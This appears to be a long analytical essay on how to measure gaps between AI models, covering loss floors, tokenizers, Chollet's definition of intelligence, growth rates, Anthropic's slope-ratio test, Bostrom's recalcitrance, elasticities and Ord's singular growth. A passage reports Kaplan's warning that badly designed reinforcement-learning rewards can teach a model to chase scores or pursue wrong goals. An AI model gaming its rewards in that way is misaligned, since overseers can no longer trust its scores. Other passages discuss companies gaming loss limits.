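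According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data. The *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens, could distort the graph. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total error of 200, but one model's tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens and the other's into 200. Their losses per token are then 0.80 and 1.00. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens on this code, GPT-4o's loss of about 0.90 would be about 0.86 with the old one. The stall would then be smaller than it appears, and the acceleration less sharp. But this change came well before 2026, so it can't explain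 the drop that year unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

Anthropic's data give some further reason to think OpenAI's drop isn't just a quirk of its test set. Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1, in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports a sharp fall in loss for the November model, which also scored well above the company's best public model on tests of overall capability. But this fall came months later than OpenAI's, and one model is weak evidence of a trend.

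### The unknown floor

Part of any text is unpredictable, however intelligent the predictor. If half of all programmers would call a certain variable "total" and the other half "sum", the best possible prediction gives each name a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 on that token. The average of these unavoidable errors is the *floor* below which the loss can't fall. OpenAI doesn't know the floor for its own test set, and can't find it by looking at where models fail, because a pattern too difficult for every existing model looks just like chance, as an encrypted message does to anyone without the key.

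The floor matters because there is a good argument for measuring progress by the error that remains above it. Researchers commonly describe the relation between loss and computing power C by a formula of the form

L = F + A / C^a,

where F is the floor and A and a are constants. On this formula, each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same proportion of L − F. It doesn't remove the same amount of L.

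Now compare the drop from 0.99 to 0.91, which separates GPT-3.5 from GPT-4, with a later drop from 0.80 to 0.76. In loss itself, the later drop is half as large. As proportions of the error above the floor, the two are equal when

0.08 / (0.99 − F) = 0.04 / (0.80 − F),

which gives F = 0.61. With a lower floor the earlier drop is larger, and with a higher floor the later one is.

| Floor | Share of removable error cut, 0.99 to 0.91 | Share cut, 0.80 to 0.76 | Second ÷ first |
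|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 5.0% | 0.62 |
| 0.40 | 13.6% | 10.0% | 0.74 |
| 0.61 | 21.1% | 21.1% | 1 |
| 0.67 | 25.0% | 30.8% | 1.23 |

The floor must lie below the loss of the best model anyone can build, so if Pachocki is right to expect models at 0.68, the floor is below 0.68. The later step is then between 0.62 and 1.29 times the size of the earlier one. That range is too wide to tell which step is larger, but at least by this measure, neither is far larger than the other.

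A drop in loss from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, is slightly smaller than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (0.07 against 0.08). As a proportion of the removable error, it is larger wherever the floor is, and more than twice as large if the floor is at 0.61. METR's acceleration also remains when measured proportionally. If we compare the two rates of decline at losses of 0.90 and 0.80, the proportional rate rose about eightfold with a floor of zero and about elevenfold with a floor of 0.61.

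Pachocki expects that near the floor, progress in loss will appear to slow while smaller gains correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. This may be true, but the formula doesn't establish it, because it relates loss to computing power and not to what a model gains by removing the last predictable errors. Removing some of those errors might require deep reasoning about what a program does, while removing others might require knowing the habits of one particular programmer at OpenAI, which would make a model hardly any more intelligent.

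### Equal loss, unequal models

Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss, as Pachocki acknowledges. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this the main point of his reply on 4 December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting, for example, how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using loss as a limit, but his figures are also relevant to using it to measure gaps. The figures compare loss with Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capability index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article.

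| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rises by 22 points while the loss falls by about 0.002. The pattern is the same on a smaller scale for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have almost identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

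The sizes of these differences may not be meaningful, since index points aren't known to be equal units. The order of o3 and GPT-4.5 doesn't depend on equal units. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less capable by the index, and no monotone rescaling of either measure would make the two measures rank the models the same way. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

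Pachocki separates creating a base model from *eliciting* its abilities, and proposes loss as a measure of the first. He could reply that most of what o3 could do was already latent in a base model like GPT-4o's, and needed the right training to bring it out. The figures for GPT-4.5 partly support him. GPT-4.5 wasn't trained to reason at length before answering, but still scored ten points above GPT-4o, which suggests that better pretraining produces a more capable model when later training doesn't change too much.

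The reply works for comparing the potential of two base models, but not for measuring how far apart two finished systems are, which is what people usually mean when they call a new model a big leap. Measured by loss, OpenAI made almost no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet hardly anyone who had used both would have called the gap small. thezvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

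A cleaner test would compare several base models with different losses but the same later training. The models in the table come close to the opposite experiment, in which the loss stays the same and the later training changes. Changing the later training alone moved the index by 22 points. So although Pachocki observed that a model with a loss of 0.76 began solving open problems, we can't tell how much of that achievement was due to its loss.

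### Different test sets, and reasons to cheat

OpenAI's figures compare OpenAI's models with one another. Comparing them with other companies' models is difficult because companies use different tokenizers and test sets. In one case, with OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, using the same tokenizer, and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, called this a special case and suggested that companies report *bits per byte* instead, as thezvi recounts. This measure divides the total error by the length of the raw text, which is the same for everyone. The two models in the earlier example, with losses of 0.80 and 1.00 on the same file, would both score 0.29 bits per byte.

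Bits per byte solves the problem of different tokenizers, but not of different test sets. Code is a suitable test for today's models, which companies train heavily on code, but Pachocki concedes that it is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. A test set of novels or medical records would have a different floor and might put the same models at different distances. Kaplan therefore says that one can compare the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). But the test set can affect the shapes too. If Anthropic's had a higher floor, its curve would flatten sooner, even if its models were improving just as fast.

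According to IT之家, Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate the measure, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A company that wanted to look advanced could train on text resembling the test set. Under a limit, a company might be tempted to remove such text from its training data instead, so that its model's loss stayed above the limit while its other abilities kept improving. An outside body could make this harder by keeping the test text secret and replacing it regularly, but each new text would have its own floor, so someone would have to link the old scores to the new ones, much as Epoch links easy benchmarks to hard ones.

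A company could also get around a limit without interfering with the test, by shifting its effort to reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects a limit that covers only pretraining to push companies to make this shift, and considers the shift risky because badly designed rewards can directly teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. The shift would also make loss a worse measure of the gap between finished models, since more of each step between models would come from training that leaves the loss unchanged.

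## Rate-based definitions

A *rate-based definition* measures the gap between two agents by speed, whereas test scores, chess ratings and prediction errors describe what an agent can do at a given moment. Such a definition may compare how fast each agent learns from a given amount of experience or computing power, how fast it improves technology or other agents, or how much the pace of progress changes after the agent arrives.

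Speeds have a true zero, so "twice as fast" has a definite meaning. But learning, improving technology and speeding up AI research can each happen without the others. A toddler learns a language in a few years but improves no technology, and a new chip factory could speed up AI research although it doesn't learn.

### Learning from little experience

The best-known definition based on learning comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a task doesn't show intelligence, because designers can build knowledge into a system from the start (its *priors*) or give it unlimited practice (its *experience*). A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, since nobody is born knowing the game, but a chess program may play well only because its programmers were good at learning.

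Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. For each task, the core of his formula is

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

All three quantities are relative to the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the system's starting state already supplies, and experience is the relevant information it picks up in training. Generalisation difficulty is the share that one couldn't get from the training examples alone. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The first, with priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.4, scores 1. The second, with priors of 0.4 and experience of 0.6, scores 0.5, so it is half as intelligent on this task.

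Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The definition is more useful for the conditions it sets on a fair comparison. Both systems should face the same range of tasks and aim for the same level of skill, and the tester should equalise, or at least account for, their priors and experience. Chollet designed the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus to rely only on priors as close as possible to those humans are born with.

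These conditions are hard to meet when one learner is a child and the other a language model. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 55 days, according to notes in Epoch AI's data. A child might hear and read something like 100 million words by age thirteen. The model used more than 100,000 times as much text, but the child took about 86 times as long. Which of them learns faster depends on whether one counts words or days, and they may not have learned the same things. The child also starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and it's unclear how many words of experience that is worth.

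Counting the examples a learner needs to reach some level of skill avoids one problem with test scores, because the count stays the same under any monotone rescaling of skill. But the choice of level can change which learner counts as faster. Suppose Ada needs 100 examples to get 80% of questions right and 1,000 to get 95% right, while Bo needs 200 and 500. Ada learns twice as fast as Bo up to the lower level, but half as fast up to the higher one.

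A rate of learning also depends on what counts as the learner. After training, a language model usually learns only from what it is given in a conversation, and forgets it when the conversation ends. How efficiently the model learns this way is a different quantity from how efficiently the training process turned trillions of tokens into the model. Chollet's complaint about chess programs was that people confuse the process with its product, and it's easy to make the same mistake with language models.

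### How fast brains and economies grew

Speed of improvement seems easier to compare across very different agents, since one only has to look at what changed and how quickly. Biologists have a unit for this, the *darwin*, which is a change of one in the natural logarithm of a trait per million years:

rate = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / (time in millions of years).

The brains of our ancestors and their relatives grew from about 450 cm³ three million years ago to about 1,350 cm³ now. The natural logarithm of this threefold increase is 1.10, and dividing by three million years gives a rate of 0.37 darwins (log units per million years).

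The economist Robin Hanson describes human history as a series of *growth modes*, periods in which the world economy doubled at a roughly steady rate. It doubled about every 250,000 years while people foraged, every 900 years while they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Hanson uses these modes to think about what might come next, not to measure intelligence, but one can put them on the same scale as brains.

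| What grew | Doubling time | Rate in darwins |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volume, past three million years | 1.9 million years | 0.37 |
| World economy, foraging | 250,000 years | 2.8 |
| World economy, farming | 900 years | 770 |
| World economy, industry | 15 years | 46,000 |

Yudkowsky and others have treated evolution as a kind of designer much slower than a human engineer. The table doesn't establish how much slower, because doubling brain volume and doubling economic output are different achievements that have only the factor of two in common. If ability rose as the square of brain volume, for example, evolution's rate would be 0.73 darwins rather than 0.37.

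The periods also differ greatly in length, which biases the comparison. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich found in 1983 that measured rates of evolution are much higher over short intervals. Over millions of years, bursts of change in opposite directions cancel out and long pauses bring down the average. The industrial figure covers a couple of centuries, and this shorter period may be part of the reason it is higher than the figure for brains.

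### The same brains at a different pace

A more serious problem appears within the human rows. Humans 50,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do. A baby from that time, raised in a modern family, would presumably learn to read and perhaps to program. But the industrial economy doubles about 17,000 times as fast as the foraging one did, so if we measured intelligence by how fast people improve their technology, the gap between early humans and us would be vast.

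The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that humans differ from other species mostly in their ability to learn from one another, which lets knowledge accumulate over many lifetimes. European explorers often starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers, though intelligent, lacked local knowledge. Henrich also describes isolated groups that shrank and lost the ability to make complex things such as boats. Their pace of progress was negative during the loss, but it would be absurd to conclude that their intelligence was negative.

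Before they started farming, anatomically modern humans already depended on cooking, grinding and other elaborate ways of preparing food, which each generation had to learn from the last. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were barely more intelligent than chimpanzees and became intelligent later, even though the more than 100,000 years they took to start farming might raise doubts about their ability.

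The same could happen with machines. If someone had taken today's chips and training code back to 1950, when there was no internet to train on, the resulting model would have been far worse than today's, even though the learning method was identical.

A defender of the definition can reply that it measures humanity as a whole, not individual humans. Humanity can do more than it could 50,000 years ago, and perhaps it is fair to call it more intelligent. This reply is consistent, but people who ask how far a new AI model is ahead of humans usually want to compare it with a person or a company's staff. Comparing it with eight billion people and their libraries would give a very different answer.

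Another repair is to hold population, tools and starting knowledge fixed, and ask how fast each agent would improve things under the same conditions. Suppose that

pace = ability × useful knowledge × number of people sharing ideas.

If perhaps five million people lived by foraging shortly before farming began, population has since grown about 1,600-fold. Under this formula, that growth reduces the 17,000-fold difference in pace to about tenfold, and a tenfold growth in useful knowledge would account for the rest. The formula would then give early and modern humans equal ability, as it should.

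Fixing the conditions under which agents are compared works neatly only if the factors that determine their pace multiply. A chimpanzee and a human given the same pile of stones and sticks may both make some simple tools, but only the human would get anything out of a university library. The gap between them therefore depends on which starting knowledge is held fixed, and with the library it becomes infinite because the chimpanzee's pace is zero. Fixing the conditions seems to work much better for agents that can use the same resources, such as human researchers and AI models.

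### A research contest on equal terms

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) comes fairly close to this kind of controlled comparison. It uses eight open-ended problems typical of AI research to test how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments, so a model can't score higher by being a better programmer. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a chip widely used in AI, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

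Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and took the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. A model that reaches the baseline's score with half the experimental computing counts as having twice the *experimental taste*. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of twenty models, had 2.3 times the baseline's taste. If the human had needed all 40 hours of computing on some problem, Opus 5.5 would have needed about 17. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small.

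The baseline is the best of a few experts, not the best researcher in the world. With 24 experts and eight problems, there were about three for each. The AI Futures Project now estimates that top researchers have four times the taste of the median one, and assumes that the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve. On those assumptions the best of three typical experts has about 1.5 times the median's taste. Opus 5.5 would then have about 3.4 times, slightly less than a top researcher. (A single attempt is also partly luck, and this calculation ignores that.)

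The experiments show improvement accelerating on one measure but not on another. Measured by computing saved, taste doubled about every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025 and about every 3 months after that. Measured by final scores, scaled to make different problems comparable, performance doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

Diminishing returns can make a score-based measure disagree with a rate-based one. Suppose an expert scores 60 after 10 hours of computing, 66 after 20 and 70 after 40, and three successive models score 60, 66 and 70. The models' scores rise by 10% and then by 6%, which looks like a slowdown. But the expert would need twice as many hours to match each later model as to match the one before it, so measured in hours, each model is twice as good as the last. Forecasters of AI progress may well prefer to measure in hours, because computing power limits how many experiments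 a company can run. That doesn't necessarily make hours the better measure of the gap between two models.

TasteVal fixes the computing budget, but not total cost or prior knowledge. Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the human experts, so its lead per dollar would be far larger than 2.3. It had also learned from a huge amount of published research beforehand. By Chollet's conditions, TasteVal therefore measures a skill rather than the ability to acquire one. For someone who wants to know how fast AI will improve AI, the skill is probably what matters, however it was acquired.

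### Five months ahead of trend

One can also measure how the pace of progress changed when an agent arrived, without considering how the agent works. The most detailed public attempt at this is Anthropic's, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. The technical report published with the model introduced a test for acceleration. The test uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index, which draws on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks.

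The scores of Anthropic's best models rose along a fairly straight line, at about 13.6 points a year, through the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line. Dividing 5.8 by 13.6 gives 0.43 years, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend. If that trend had continued, Anthropic would have reached the same score in September.

To measure how much the pace changed, Anthropic chose a breakpoint, fitted one line to the models before it and another to the models after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. This *slope ratio* ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three previous models was the breakpoint.

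A simplified version shows why the range is so wide. Suppose every earlier model was exactly on the old line, and a new model arrives *w* months after the breakpoint, *m* months ahead of the line. It has covered *w* + *m* months of normal progress in *w* months, so

slope ratio = 1 + *m*/*w*.

With *m* at 5.1 months, the ratio depends entirely on how far back one starts.

| Breakpoint | Months before Mythos Preview | Slope ratio |
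|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| One year earlier | 12 | 1.4 |
| Two years earlier | 24 | 1.2 |

The model and its lead are the same in every row. This is Gingerich's problem again, with short windows giving high rates.

Release dates matter just as much. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, its lead would have shrunk to about three months and the window since Opus 4.6 would have grown to four, reducing the ratio from 3.6 to 1.8. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic probably evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than its other models, in which case the dates understate its lead. But a company can announce a model sooner if it isn't preparing a general release, which would exaggerate the lead.

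The score itself is also uncertain. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure such a capable model precisely, and Anthropic worried most that another reasonable choice of benchmarks would have shown a different jump.

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored only about one point above the old line, well within the error. thezvi takes this as evidence that Mythos Preview owed its lead to being a larger model than the Opus series. If a general improvement in Anthropic's methods had caused the jump, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. But Opus 4.7's score is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview sped up later research, because nine days left hardly any time for that. The score also doesn't affect the slope ratio, which uses only models that set a new record.

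Opus 4.8 was also on the old trend line. In July, Opus 5 became the first Opus model above it, at about the level of the earlier Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic didn't interpret this as further acceleration, though it called the evidence inconclusive. By September, after Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably shifted the trend line up once without making it steeper.

If the line moves up by 5.8 points and then continues at 13.6 points a year, Anthropic stays five months ahead of where it would have been, but its pace doesn't change. A definition based on the change of pace would therefore put the size of this step at zero in the long run, which seems wrong for a model that was plainly a large improvement on its predecessor. The definition instead measures whether a model helped to bring about the next improvements.

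These comparisons also involve small differences on an index that keeps changing. Between July and September, Anthropic refitted the index with new data, and Opus 5's score fell from 162.1 to 160.7 even though the model hadn't changed. That drop equals more than a month of progress at the old pace.

### An acceleration that lasted

Epoch AI found a more durable change in its own index. It took the highest score on each date from December 2021 to December 2025, which left 17 record-setting models out of 149. It then tested 5,000 possible breakpoints, and 8 April 2024 fitted best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, almost 90% faster.

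The window after this breakpoint is twenty months, compared with two to a few months for Mythos Preview. By the formula above, a single jump could produce the same ratio over that time only if it put the field 17 months ahead. So Epoch's result is much less likely to come from one unusual model. It is still imprecise, with 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint's date.

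Epoch compared its bent line only with a single straight line, not with a smooth curve. If the pace had risen steadily by about 36% a year, with no break, its average after April 2024 would also have been about 1.85 times its average before. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, starting in October 2024.

The cause of the April 2024 acceleration is also unclear. Epoch links it to reasoning models and to companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. But o1-preview, the first well-known reasoning model, came out in September, just after the end of Epoch's interval for the breakpoint, though companies had presumably been working on such methods for some time. Few people would credit the best models of that April, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, with nearly doubling the speed of AI research. An acceleration can come from a new training method, more chips or more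 money rather than from a more intelligent agent.

The acceleration also changes the meaning of "months ahead", because a month of progress covers more points when progress is faster. At the pace before April 2024, a lead of 5.8 points would have equaled more than eight months of progress instead of five, assuming that Anthropic's points are about the same size as Epoch's.

### How much did the AI contribute?

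To attribute a change of pace to an agent, we need to know what would have happened without it. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic points out that a model's place on the trend line reflects how it was built, so it can reflect help from earlier models but not from the model itself. Any contribution from Mythos Preview would show up only in its successors. Taken literally, the slope ratio at a model's release therefore does not measure that model's effect on progress.

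Anthropic also interviewed the people involved in the jump and concluded that human research explained the gains it could identify. Outsiders can't check this, because the company regards the details as sensitive. Some staff had at first credited Mythos Preview itself with major discoveries, but Anthropic found that the model's contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed. In some cases, the model had only carried out an approach that a person had specified.

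One can instead ask researchers how much the model speeds them up. Anthropic's technical staff estimated, on average, that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. METR later suspected that these estimates were too high. Even a true fourfold gain in productivity wouldn't make progress four times as fast, since researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Anthropic estimated that the model made overall progress less than twice as fast, and thought that reaching a twofold speedup would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold.

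How much depends on this conversion is easy to see with a simple formula, in which progress rises as a power of productivity:

speed of progress = (productivity gain)^*e*.

If a fortyfold gain doubles the speed of progress, *e* is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. That makes *e* about 0.4, and a gain of less than sixfold would double the speed. The disagreement is about how much research depends on labour rather than computing power, not about the model's abilities.

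According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated by November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. The estimate concerns an internal model that Anthropic hasn't released. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling, which falls within that range. Anthropic decided that its newly released Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross this threshold, and thezvi objects to that decision.

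Even a firm figure of 1.9 would measure the combined effect of AI assistance, not the gap between the newest model and the one before. If the previous model had already made research 1.6 times as fast, the new one would have raised the pace by about a fifth. To measure this gap directly, a company could switch a random half of its teams back to the old model. But the teams would still share chips and ideas, so some of the new model's benefit would reach the teams without it, and the measured gap would be too small.

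## Derivatives, and which conclusions survive a change of scale

A derivative is the rate at which one quantity changes with another. A *derivative-based definition* uses such a rate to measure a gap, for example by how steeply capability was rising when a new model arrived, or by how much capability an extra unit of computing adds. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the slope unchanged, so a derivative doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is set, but it is still affected by unequal units.

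Suppose A is one measure of an AI system's capability, and B = g(A) is a smooth monotone rescaling of it. By the chain rule,

dB/dt = g′(A) × dA/dt.

The speed on the new scale is the old speed multiplied by g′(A), which is how much the new scale stretches the old one at level A. If two companies both pass a score of 100, one gaining 20 points a year and the other 10, their speeds on a natural-logarithm scale are 0.2 and 0.1 a year. The stretch is the same for both, so the first company is twice as fast on either scale. But if the second company is instead at 400 and gaining 40 points a year, it is twice as fast as the first in points and half as fast in logarithms (0.1 against 0.2).

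Ratios of speed at the same level of capability survive a change of scale because they are ratios of time. Being twice as fast means crossing the same short stretch of capability in half the time, however the stretch is numbered. An estimate that AI makes research 1.9 times as fast therefore doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence, as long as it compares progress with and without AI from the same starting point. A slope ratio usually does depend on the scale, because it compares a company's speed now with its speed at lower scores. A sudden break in the trend is an exception, because the score is the same just before and just after the break, so no smooth rescaling changes the ratio of the two speeds there. But scores from a handful of models aren't enough to distinguish a sudden break from a gradual bend.

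Acceleration is the second derivative:

d²B/dt² = g′(A) × d²A/dt² + g″(A) × (dA/dt)².

The last term comes from the curvature of the new scale, and it can cancel or outweigh the first. For example, capability that doubles every year is accelerating, but its base-2 logarithm rises by 1 a year, so progress is steady on that scale.

Scoring each level by the date on which AI reached it turns any history that keeps rising into a straight line. Whether progress is accelerating therefore always depends partly on the scale.

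### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known formula for the growth of machine intelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

dI/dt = O / R.

Here I is a system's intelligence, O is *optimization power*, the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is *recalcitrance*, the system's resistance to improvement. Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* describes recalcitrance as the work needed to raise intelligence by one unit. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, points out that the formula is then true by definition. It still needs an interval scale for intelligence, so that "one unit" is the same amount everywhere, and a ratio scale for work. Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) notes that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities.

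The formula describes an intelligence explosion once the system does most of the work of improving itself. Hoffman states that this requires assuming intelligence is a kind of optimization power, so the two can share units. A system with twice the intelligence then does twice as much work on improving itself, an assumption close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis. With suitable units, dI/dt = I/R, where I is intelligence and R is recalcitrance, and the outcome depends on how R changes.

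| Recalcitrance | Growth equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| rises in proportion to intelligence | dI/dt = 1 | a steady number of points a year |
| stays constant | dI/dt = I | exponential growth |
| falls in proportion to intelligence | dI/dt = I² | infinite intelligence in finite time |

Benthall thinks recalcitrance could well rise because the easiest improvements come first, which is also why Thorstad expects gains to shrink. If recalcitrance rises linearly, growth settles to a constant pace and there is no explosion.

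But whether recalcitrance rises depends on the scale. In the middle row of the table, recalcitrance is constant. If we instead measure intelligence by its logarithm, J = ln I, the same system gains one unit of J in each unit of time. It still does the same amount of work, which is e^J in terms of the new score, so the work needed per unit of J, which is the recalcitrance, now rises exponentially even though the system's history hasn't changed.

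The same problem affects one of Benthall's own arguments, about a system that improves its ability to predict. No system can be more than perfectly accurate, so Benthall concludes that recalcitrance becomes infinite as accuracy approaches that limit. But suppose each extra correct decimal place takes one more hour of work. Recalcitrance then goes to infinity if we measure progress by the reduction in error, because each hour removes a tenth as much error as the one before, but it stays constant if we count decimal places. The twentieth decimal place may be useless, but that depends on what the predictions are for.

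Hoffman's assumption does settle the scale, because it equates a system's intelligence with the amount of improving work it does. But twice the intelligence then no longer implies twice the ability at anything else. A commenter on the reading-group guide illustrates this with computers of different power. One computer might count as twice as intelligent as another because it calculates twice as many square roots in the same time. Or it might be ahead by only a constant amount, because it can forecast the weather a fixed number of days further into the future.

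*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to a critical review of Bostrom's book, collects his caveats about the equations. He says they are "intended for illustration only" and that treating intelligence as a single dimension is a simplification. One of his example curves reaches infinity after 18 months, but he adds that a real system would hit the physical limits of information processing first. He also says that even if we knew a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do.

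### Returns to intelligence as an elasticity

Economists ask a similar question about feedback without using recalcitrance. They estimate an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply this to AI. If the pace of improvement depends on the current level A by the formula

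dA/dt = k × A^r,

then r is the elasticity. With r at 0.5, doubling A makes improvement 41% faster. The growth rate in percent then falls as A rises, and progress slows to less than exponential. With r at 1, growth is exponential. With r above 1, the growth rate keeps rising even if nobody adds researchers or computing power, which Cunningham and colleagues call *self-sustaining acceleration*.

Percentage changes are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. Suppose the elasticity is 0.8 when A is 10, and we then add 10 to every score. A is now 20, so a 1% rise is 0.2 points. That was a 2% rise on the old scale, so it makes improvement about 1.6% faster. The elasticity has risen from 0.8 to 1.6, crossing the threshold, although the AI has not changed. The zero on Epoch's capability index is set by convention, so an elasticity with respect to its scores is meaningless. *A Mathematical Framework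 for AI Singularity* (2025) handles this ambiguity by fixing one canonical scale for capability, which makes elasticities definite, but only by convention.

On a scale with a true zero, replacing A with A^p, for positive p, changes the elasticity from r to 1 + (r − 1)/p but never moves it across the threshold of 1. For example, an elasticity of 1.5 becomes 1.25 if we square the scores and 2 if we take their square roots. Taking logarithms doesn't preserve the threshold. Exponential growth has an elasticity of 1, but its logarithm grows at a constant rate, which has an elasticity of 0.

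Cunningham and colleagues avoid much of the problem by choosing a physical quantity for A. Their *algorithmic efficiency* doubles when a company can reach the same level of capability with half the computing power. It rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 by one simple measure, the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2's prediction error.

Capability then enters only as a middle step, because greater efficiency makes models more capable and more capable models speed up research. Suppose doubling efficiency adds 5 points to a capability index, and each point makes research 9% more productive. Doubling efficiency then makes research about 54% more productive. If we make each point half as large, the doubling adds 10 points worth 4.4% each, which gives the same 54%. Stretching the scale unevenly doesn't change the result either, provided we measure both effects at the same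 level of capability.

In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues find that acceleration would sustain itself if each point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the figure has averaged about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising recently. A percentage per point needs only an interval scale, so the index's conventional zero doesn't affect the result. But averaging over several years assumes that a point at the start of the period is the same size as a point at the end.

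Measured progress in efficiency also depends on which older algorithm one uses for comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points out that some inventions help large training runs more than small ones. With different comparison algorithms, the same series of models can show exponential progress in efficiency, none at all, or something in between.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) keeps an abstract level of technology but uses only quantities that don't depend on its units. Its model has two kinds of progress, both of which rise as powers of the technology level. *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is the research output that AI produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing. Squaring the technology level would halve the elasticities that describe it but leave their ratios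 unchanged, so no elasticity has a meaningful value by itself.

Tadepalli uses these ratios to calculate how many times two quantities double when cumulative research effort doubles once. The supply of automated research labour doubles 1.07 times (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), and the most research that people and unlimited AI labour could do together doubles 3.45 times (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion requires both numbers to exceed 1, which happens in 49% of the simulations. Neither number depends on the scale used to measure technology, so the remaining uncertainty is about the facts.

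### Reaching infinity in finite time

An elasticity describes growth at one level of capability. Ord asks what happens over the whole range, and he doesn't assume that improvement follows a power of A. He starts from the more general equation

dA/dt = f(A),

where f can be any function that stays positive. Gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

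t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If this integral is finite, A reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord calls this *singular growth*. For example, if f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, reaching 2 takes half a year, reaching 4 takes another quarter, reaching 8 another eighth, and A becomes infinite at the end of the first year. If f(A) = A, every doubling takes about 0.69 years and A never becomes infinite.

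Growth between these two is *super-exponential*, meaning that it eventually overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord's example is f(A) = A × ln A. If A starts at 2.7, it is about 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and 530 million after three. He suggests this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. Even a monthly growth rate that rose by ten percentage points every month forever (10%, 20%, 30% and so on) would never make A infinite.

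Ord shows that singular growth survives many rescalings, even though f depends on how we measure A. He calls two measures *similar* if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. A score and its logarithm are similar, so if one reaches infinity on some date, the other reaches it on the same date.

| Growth equation | Growth of A | Growth of ln A | Infinite in finite time? |
|---|---|---|---|
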